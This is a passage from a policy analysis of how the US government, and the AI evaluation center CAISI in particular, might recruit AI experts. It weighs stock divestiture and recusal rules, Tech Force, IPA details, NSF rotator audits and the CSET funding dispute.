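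The 500 engineers are also weak evidence that keeping equity helps. Most are early in their careers and probably had little stock to protect. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI, before the Justice Department had said anything about RSUs in such programs. Tech Force is larger, but that may be because it has a centralized application process and help from more than 30 companies.

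Officials have blamed the program's delays on hiring procedures rather than on rules about shares. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained that bringing recruits on board could take a month even after the program had found them. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval program for cloud services, blamed the hiring preference for veterans. However, both would mainly see people who had applied, not anyone who stayed away to keep their shares.

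OPM could learn more by comparing its partner companies. According to the program's website, a company's nominees are expected to take unpaid leave or resign. Their stock is more likely to keep vesting if they take leave. If managers joined readily from companies that let stock keep vesting but rarely from similar companies that didn't, unvested equity would be a likely reason. But OPM would still learn little about divestiture unless some of the managers also had to sell their vested shares.

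### The ethics lawyers' objections

Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, thinks the danger lies in section 208, which the Justice Department opinion barely discusses. He told Nextgov/FCW that nobody could judge how easy recusal would be without knowing what each recruit would do. He said that someone who advised the government on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" in the Bush administration, and that he would not have wanted an ethics lawyer to "babysit" them.

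Michael Fallings, a lawyer who represents public sector workers, asked whether someone with two employers would be more loyal to the company or the government. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group CREW raised a similar objection and asked why the government was bringing in people with outside ties after pushing out thousands of its own technologists.

OPM responds that the stock pays for earlier work, that recruits will recuse themselves, and that the opinion gives companies and agencies the clarity they need to bring in talented people for short periods. Kupor compares the vesting of old awards to an incidental event unrelated to the government job.

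A company that awarded RSUs in 2024 under its normal policy can hardly have been paying for a Tech Force job that didn't exist until December 2025. That is a good answer to the charge that companies are buying influence with RSUs. It doesn't answer Painter's objection, because a recruit can have a conflict of interest even if he acquired the stock innocently. Kupor's Robinhood shares became a problem only after the company joined Tech Force, and a change in a manager's duties could likewise create a conflict.

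OPM's answer also doesn't address loyalty. A manager who expects to return to his company next year has a reason not to upset it, even if he has divested all his stock in it. Resigning would weaken that reason, but people who resign lose the unvested stock and the guaranteed job that make the program attractive. The guaranteed job may matter to recruits as much as the shares, since the executives Light and Thomas surveyed cared more about a right to return than about easier conflict laws.

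These risks are probably acceptable for an agency that wants help with its payroll system, because few of its decisions affect an AI company and an ethics official can identify most of those that do in advance. Nearly all of CAISI's decisions affect AI companies, so Painter's objection is much stronger there.

### Other ways to serve without selling

Tech Force is one of several arrangements that let people work for the government while keeping a financial tie to industry. None has produced clear evidence that letting people keep their equity increases recruitment.

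| Arrangement | What happens to pay and shares | Known recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Force managers | Company pay stops, old RSUs may continue to vest, and the program doesn't require a sale | First manager started by June 2026 |
| Detachment 201 | Executives can keep their company jobs | Seven by June 2026 |
| 2002 technology exchange | The company could go on paying salary and benefits | Unclear |
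| AI reserve corps | The company could go on paying salary and granting equity | None, as it is a proposal |
| Contractors | The contractor pays its staff, and section 208 does not apply to them | No figures for AI shareholders |

#### Detachment 201

Detachment 201 is an Army Reserve unit that commissions technology executives as lieutenant colonels to advise senior military officials. The first group, in June 2025, included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, and Kevin Weil, formerly OpenAI's chief product officer. Three more executives joined on 10 June 2026, according to *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026), bringing the total to seven.

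At least some of these executives have kept their company jobs, so they presumably still own company stock. People with very valuable holdings will evidently serve if the government lets them remain in industry. But seven executives are a tiny sample, and the offer is also attractive because it is part-time, carries a military rank and gives them direct access to senior officials. An evaluator's job has none of these advantages, so the same people might not take one even if they could keep their shares.

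The unit has also drawn criticism over conflicts of interest because, according to Stan, its members' companies hold billions of dollars in defense contracts. An adviser can avoid particular contracts and still give general advice on modernization, but a model evaluator can't do the job by giving general advice.

#### The 2002 exchange program

Congress created a more generous program than Tech Force in 2002, when the E-Government Act set up the Information Technology Exchange Program. Companies could lend technology staff to federal agencies for three months to a year, with a possible extension of up to another year. They could keep paying those staff because Congress wrote an exception for the program into section 209. The conflict-of-interest rules in section 208 still applied.

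Borrowed staff therefore didn't have to give up their salary, unvested stock or job. If those losses were the main thing keeping technologists out of government, the program should have been popular. But it isn't clear how many people took part, so the program can't settle the question. The authority to begin new exchanges lasted only five years, which limited the program's growth regardless of demand.

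Low participation would have been hard to interpret in any case, because a company that loses a skilled employee while still paying the salary may refuse to lend staff who are willing to go. The Defense Department has a similar program today, which FedScoop described in June as in active use. A count of its participants would be more relevant to AI than figures from the 2000s, particularly if it showed how many owned stock in companies affected by their work.

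#### An AI reserve corps

LawAI proposes a national AI reserve corps for emergencies. Experts from companies, universities and nonprofits would get security clearances in advance, train together perhaps twice a year, and work for the government for days or weeks in a crisis. They would serve as special government employees (SGEs), who are exempt from section 209, so their companies could keep paying them and granting them stock, which LawAI wants the government to encourage.

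Section 208 would still apply, so a reservist from the company whose model had caused the crisis would need a waiver to work on the crisis. LawAI suggests barriers that would keep such reservists away from certain information and decisions. These would help the government enforce recusal, but it would still lose the reservist's help.

A large corps could cope with this better than CAISI can. Suppose it had 60 members, ten from each of six companies, and one company's model caused an emergency. Under the narrow reading, the government could call on the 50 members from the other five companies. Under the broad reading, all 60 might have a conflict, and the corps would need enough people from universities and nonprofits to respond without them. That company's engineers could still explain their model to the government as company representatives, without becoming officials.

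Several researchers at frontier AI companies told LawAI in interviews that they, and probably their colleagues, would be less likely to work for a program run by the Department of Homeland Security, because of its reputation for bureaucracy and because they objected to some of its work. The choice of agency could therefore affect whether researchers join, even if they can keep all their shares.

The corps is still a proposal, so it has no recruitment record. If the government created the corps, it could test the effect of equity by offering some reservists regular posts after their tours. Those who had served gladly for three weeks but refused a two-year job might have done so because they wanted to keep their shares, but the pay cut or the move could equally be the reason.

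#### Contractors

Because section 208 doesn't cover contractors, CAISI could pay an outside organization to test a model even if the staff testing it owned AI shares. The contractor could also pay its staff more than the federal salary ceiling.

Contractors may not carry out "inherently governmental" work, which includes exercising discretion on the government's behalf. They can probably run tests and report the results, but a federal official has to decide how the government responds. LawAI also warns that agencies without enough expert staff to question a contractor's findings could end up accepting whatever the contractor recommends. A center that hired contractors because it couldn't recruit experts would be especially exposed to this risk.

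Choosing a contractor through the normal process can take up to two years. The government can shorten the wait by signing a general contract in advance and ordering work as it needs it. Experts told LawAI that such orders usually take a few weeks, or a month or two at most. CAISI's $10 million budget would still limit how much it could buy. Ten people at $500,000 each, roughly what software engineers earn at AI companies, would use half the budget before the contractor's overhead and profit.

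A tester with $4 million of stock in a company has the same reason to go easy on its model whether a contractor or the government pays him, and the company's rivals would have the same reason to distrust the result. CAISI could ban such holdings in the contract, but then the tester would again have to choose between his shares and the work.

Contracts could still help test whether divestiture keeps people away. If experts who had refused jobs at CAISI readily did the same work for a contractor that let them keep their shares, the ethics rules might be why they had refused. To rule out pay as the reason, the contractors would have to pay about the same as the government. LawAI gives no figures on this, and a contractor would have little reason to ask its staff whether they had considered working for CAISI.

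## Can Intergovernmental Personnel Act details bring in AI company researchers?

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) can bring in researchers who have left an AI company, but companies can't use it to lend their current staff. Under the Act, a university, nonprofit or other eligible body lends an employee to a federal agency and can go on paying her normal salary. This eases the pay gap, because the home institution doesn't have to observe the federal pay ceiling. Borrowed experts who own shares still face the same conflict-of-interest rules as the agency's own staff.

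### How a detail works

Congress passed the Act in 1970, mainly to strengthen state and local governments. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study of the practice, reports that federal agencies had begun using it to staff themselves within about five years. Organizations eligible to lend staff now include state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centers and certain nonprofits.

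For-profit companies are not eligible to lend staff under the Act, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, which have a stated public purpose. LawAI thinks OpenAI's eligibility is unclear because it has both nonprofit and for-profit parts, and the answer may depend on which part employs the researcher. Independent researchers can't take part either, because they have no institution to lend them.

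OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the official guidance, describes the process:

1. The agency finds someone at an eligible institution. She must have worked there for at least 90 days in a career position, which rules out graduate research assistants.
2. If the institution is a nonprofit that has never lent staff before, the agency checks its tax status and governing documents. Other agencies can rely on that approval later.
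3. The agency, the institution and the employee sign a written agreement. It sets out her duties, the split of costs and the conflict laws that apply, and it should guarantee her old job or a comparable one when she returns.
4. She serves for up to two years, full-time, part-time or as needed. The agency can extend this by up to two more years if both organizations benefit.
5. She returns to her institution. Either organization can end the assignment early, and it ends at once if she stops working for the institution that lent her.

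The agency may pay all, some or none of an assignment's costs. OPM advises that whichever organization benefits more should usually pay more. A charity can also give the lending institution money to cover them. LawAI reports that an assignment usually takes three to six months to arrange, and sometimes a year.

The assignment can take the form of a detail or a temporary federal appointment:

| | Detail | Appointment |
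|---|---|---|
| Employer | The home institution, for most purposes | The federal agency |
| Pay | Usually the home salary, which may exceed the federal ceiling | A federal salary |
| Section 208 | Applies | Applies |

A detail is therefore more attractive to a well-paid expert. It is also exempt from the ban on outside pay for government work, because the Act expressly allows the home institution to share the cost.

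### From an AI company to CAISI by way of a nonprofit

Lena, another hypothetical researcher, leaves a private AI company on 1 January with $3 million of vested shares. Her salary there was $400,000. She joins a nonprofit that tests AI models and pays her $280,000. CAISI wants to borrow her for two years.

She can't sign an agreement before April. If the paperwork begins only then, she will probably start at CAISI between July and October. By that time, at least half of the one-year impartiality restriction on her old company's models will have passed.

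The detail lets the researcher keep her nonprofit salary, which is about $85,000 a year above the 2025 pay ceiling for most federal technical staff, or about $170,000 over two years. But she earns much less than she did at the company, and she lost her unvested stock when she resigned.

Her $3 million in shares poses the same problem as if CAISI had hired her directly, so she may have to recuse herself or sell them. If she sold and the shares then doubled over two years while the funds she bought instead returned 7% a year, the sale would cost her $2.57 million before tax. The extra pay would cover about a fifteenth of that.

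The months at the nonprofit could still help her, because federal ethics rules don't apply to her until she joins the government. She could wait for a tender offer or for a lock-up to end, sell without a 90-day deadline or agency approval, and arrive at CAISI with no shares. Like other ways of deferring a sale, this would help only someone willing to sell, and she wouldn't get a certificate of divestiture.

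Lena also has a new conflict of interest, because her employer's financial interests count as her own. She couldn't help CAISI decide whether to give the nonprofit a testing contract. If AI companies paid the nonprofit for evaluations, she might have to avoid other matters too.

Other agencies have handled such conflicts badly. Cui and colleagues describe an official on an IPA assignment who ran a policy division at the housing department from 2011 to 2014 while serving as deputy director of an industry-focused nonprofit. The division wrote rules for the organizations the nonprofit represented. The department's inspector general called this an inherent conflict of interest.

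A professor on full leave from a university has slightly more freedom. She may work on general rules that affect the university along with many others, but this exemption doesn't cover her own AI shares.

The government might also object if Lena had joined the nonprofit only to qualify for a detail. OPM tells agencies not to arrange assignments for an employee's personal benefit or as a way to change careers. The nonprofit must expect to gain something from lending her, and CAISI shouldn't offer her a permanent job at the end. These conditions make the Act a poor general route from AI companies into government, though a researcher who really wants to work at the nonprofit can meet them.

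### The National Science Foundation's rotating scientists

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, has long relied on borrowed scientists, whom it calls rotators, to help decide which research it funds. According to *National Science Foundation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, NSF had between 162 and 190 rotators under the Act at the end of each fiscal year from 2008 to 2017. They accounted for about 12% of its workforce and 17% of its staff costs, an average of $42.7 million a year.

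The program shows that agencies can use details to bring in people who earn more than the federal pay ceiling. In 2017, 63 of the 162 rotators had salaries above $187,000, the maximum for senior federal executives. Those 63 earned $224,000 on average, and more than half worked in computing or engineering. CAISI could use a detail to borrow a machine learning professor whose salary it couldn't offer directly.

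CAISI would probably have to pay for IPA detailees. NSF's inspector general told Congress that the agency spent over $36,000 a year more on each rotator than on a permanent employee (Lerner 2015, *Is NSF Properly Managing its Rotating Staff*). Ten detailees would cost CAISI an extra $360,000, or 3.6% of its budget, at the prices of that time. Much of the extra cost came from temporary living expenses, because 92% of the rotators came from outside the Washington area. NSF later began asking home institutions to pay 10% of salary and benefits.

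It is harder to say what the National Science Foundation (NSF) got for the money. GAO found in 2018 that the agency had not fully evaluated the program's results. NSF's *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) cites analysis suggesting that rotators made the agency's workforce more diverse and strengthened its links with institutions around the country. These benefits are useful to an agency that funds universities but matter less to a center that needs people who can test a frontier model.

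#### What auditors found about conflicts

Rotators often come from universities that apply to NSF for money, and many have NSF grants of their own. Lerner described one who arrived in March 2012 with known conflicts of interest and no plan for managing them. She finished a required ethics course on the last day of the year, after several reminders. She also reviewed a proposal that included a letter of support she had written. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015), she recommended funding the project, and NSF's chief ethics official advised ending her assignment.

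A later, wider audit by the NSF Office of Inspector General, *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017), found that NSF's computer system warned rotators when they opened a file that involved a conflict, but let them click past the warning. Auditors asked three rotators to try it, and all three got access. One, a division director, could read the confidential reviews of her own proposal. All three were visibly uncomfortable and said they wouldn't normally do this.

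The auditors also found that three rotators had submitted new research proposals in 2014 while working at NSF, which its rules forbid. NSF funded two of the proposals, for $329,667 and $783,506. Its lawyers regarded two of the three proposals as continuations of earlier work, which the rules allow. NSF also judged the risk of rotators opening their own files too low to justify changing the system.

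These findings show that recusal can depend on a busy person remembering not to open a file, though they don't show that most rotators behaved badly. If CAISI borrowed Lena while she still owned shares, it would need to block her access to her old company's test results before her first day. That would be difficult at such a small center, because her colleagues would be discussing those results around her.

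The conflicts of interest in these audits came from grants and research ties, so NSF's experience is weak evidence about people with valuable shares. Most professors who join NSF don't have to choose between taking the job and keeping several million dollars of stock.

#### A shrinking program

NSF used to let rotators run whole divisions, which OPM's guidance has not allowed since 2022. Under that guidance, a borrowed employee may lead a project but may not rate, reward or discipline federal staff. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that 27 rotators were still directly supervising 197 employees in October 2024. NSF has since moved them out of supervision, according to Zhang's *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (2026). Lena could therefore lead an evaluation at CAISI but not manage the evaluation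 team.

The agency also planned to cut its temporary staff, who include rotators and visiting scientists, from 368 to 70, according to a memo reported in E&E News' *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up*. A professor considering a detail to CAISI could reasonably worry that it would end early. But she would have a university job to go back to, so a canceled detail would hurt her much less than a canceled appointment would hurt someone who had resigned from an AI company.

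Other agencies use the Act less. Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) reported that the Defense Department counted 64 participants in fiscal 2020, though that count may have been incomplete. Defense officials attributed the low use to a lack of awareness, and staff at the department's research agency, DARPA, said salary restrictions made it harder to get the people they wanted. MeriTalk, summarizing a GAO report, wrote that OPM doesn't know how often agencies use the program. Without better records, nobody can calculate how many experts decline a detail because of their shares.

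### The Georgetown dispute

Critics also say that details let wealthy donors influence AI policy. The best-known case involves Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies AI and national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he used the Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

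The critics are concerned about where CSET's money came from. Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first large funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those restrictions.

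Senator Ted Cruz named Moskovitz in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He argued that AI fellows working in government under the Act might be shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders, and that large AI companies were using them to pursue an "anti-competitive agenda".

Buchanan told the *Examiner* that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts.

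The evidence that Anthropic's investor influenced Buchanan's work is weak. The documents show who funded CSET and who hired Buchanan, but the *Examiner* reports no instruction from a donor and acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. The government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for his White House work. Anthropic's letter, which came about four years after he joined the government, shows that the company liked the policy but doesn't show that it caused it.

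A more modest criticism, which is harder to dismiss, is that donors can influence which experts have jobs at the institutions agencies borrow from. Over time this could give a few rich people's views more weight in government, even if every detailee is honest. Section 208 covers the detailee's own investments and her employer's finances, but not the investments of someone who donates to her employer. Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

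Senator Chuck Grassley had raised a similar concern in 2023, after a news report that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of government jobs. Cui and colleagues reply that critics fail to distinguish between very different uses of the Act. They worry more about detailees who lead agencies or award grants than about those who do basic research, and they recommend more public reporting on senior assignments. They also argue that some government work would not get done without borrowed experts.

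A model evaluator doesn't fit easily into either group, because the work is technical but each result can affect a particular company. The dispute over Buchanan reached the Senate even though it did not concern shares of his own. If CAISI borrowed Lena while she owned $3 million of an AI company's stock, critics would have a much simpler case, because she would gain or lose directly.

### Should AI companies be able to lend staff?

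*Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes that Congress consider opening the Act to companies that employ AI security experts, so that agencies could call on those experts in a crisis. Agencies would choose companies and sign agreements in advance, then bring in the experts only when needed.

LawAI suggests limiting the power to people with defined AI security skills, and to cases where an agency can't find enough of them by other means. It says Congress could also limit the length of assignments, require agencies to report them, and ban borrowed staff from making policy or writing rules. LawAI is wary of allowing the power only in a declared emergency, because agencies might stretch the definition of an emergency and couldn't recruit people before one.

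One precedent is the Defense Department's Public-Private Talent Exchange, which lets company employees serve short terms in the department. Congress approved it in the defense authorization law for fiscal 2017. LawAI regards the program as evidence that lawmakers can reconcile loans of company employees with ethics rules, but says that researchers still need to study how it deals with conflicts of interest.

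#### What Theo would gain

Suppose Congress changed the law and Theo's company lent him to CAISI for two years at his full salary. The kind of unpaid leave Tech Force's managers take might already protect his job and RSUs, so the main gain would be the $400,000 in salary.

He would have to stay out of as many evaluations as he would on unpaid leave, and selling his shares wouldn't change that while he still worked for the company. The change would help a young engineer with little stock more, because she would mind the pay cut most, but she too would have to stay out of her employer's evaluations.

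LawAI recognizes this problem and says that Congress may also need to adjust the ethics rules for short crisis assignments. It doesn't propose a specific change to section 208 and leaves that question to future research.

#### The case against

The main objection is that companies could gain influence over the officials who oversee them. LawAI replies that crisis work is short and mostly technical, which leaves less room for abuse than a general assignment would. That is reasonable for an engineer who spends two weeks stopping a cyberattack, but less persuasive for CAISI's regular work, where a technical judgment can decide whether a model passes a test. An evaluator on loan from a company could go easy on a model even if barred from policymaking.

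The objection is stronger if the companies keep paying the researchers they lend. If AI companies lent CAISI ten people at $500,000 a year each, they would be contributing the equivalent of half its budget. A center that small might come to depend on the companies it tests. Under the Act's current rules, either side can end a detail at any time, so a company that disliked a finding could recall its employees. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the government to pay the salaries, but then the loans would no longer be cheap for the government.

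Companies might also refuse to lend researchers when the government most needs them. LawAI warns that an institution may want to keep its experts during a crisis, and one expert told LawAI that academics can struggle to get leave even in ordinary times. An AI company dealing with a dangerous failure in its own model would have an even stronger reason to keep its engineers.

LawAI cites no bill that would open the Act to companies. It would prefer a new hiring authority for AI crises that could also be used to hire independent researchers. Congress could exempt that authority from the usual hiring procedures and pay scales in a sentence or two, but experts hired under it would still be subject to section 208 unless Congress changed that law as well.
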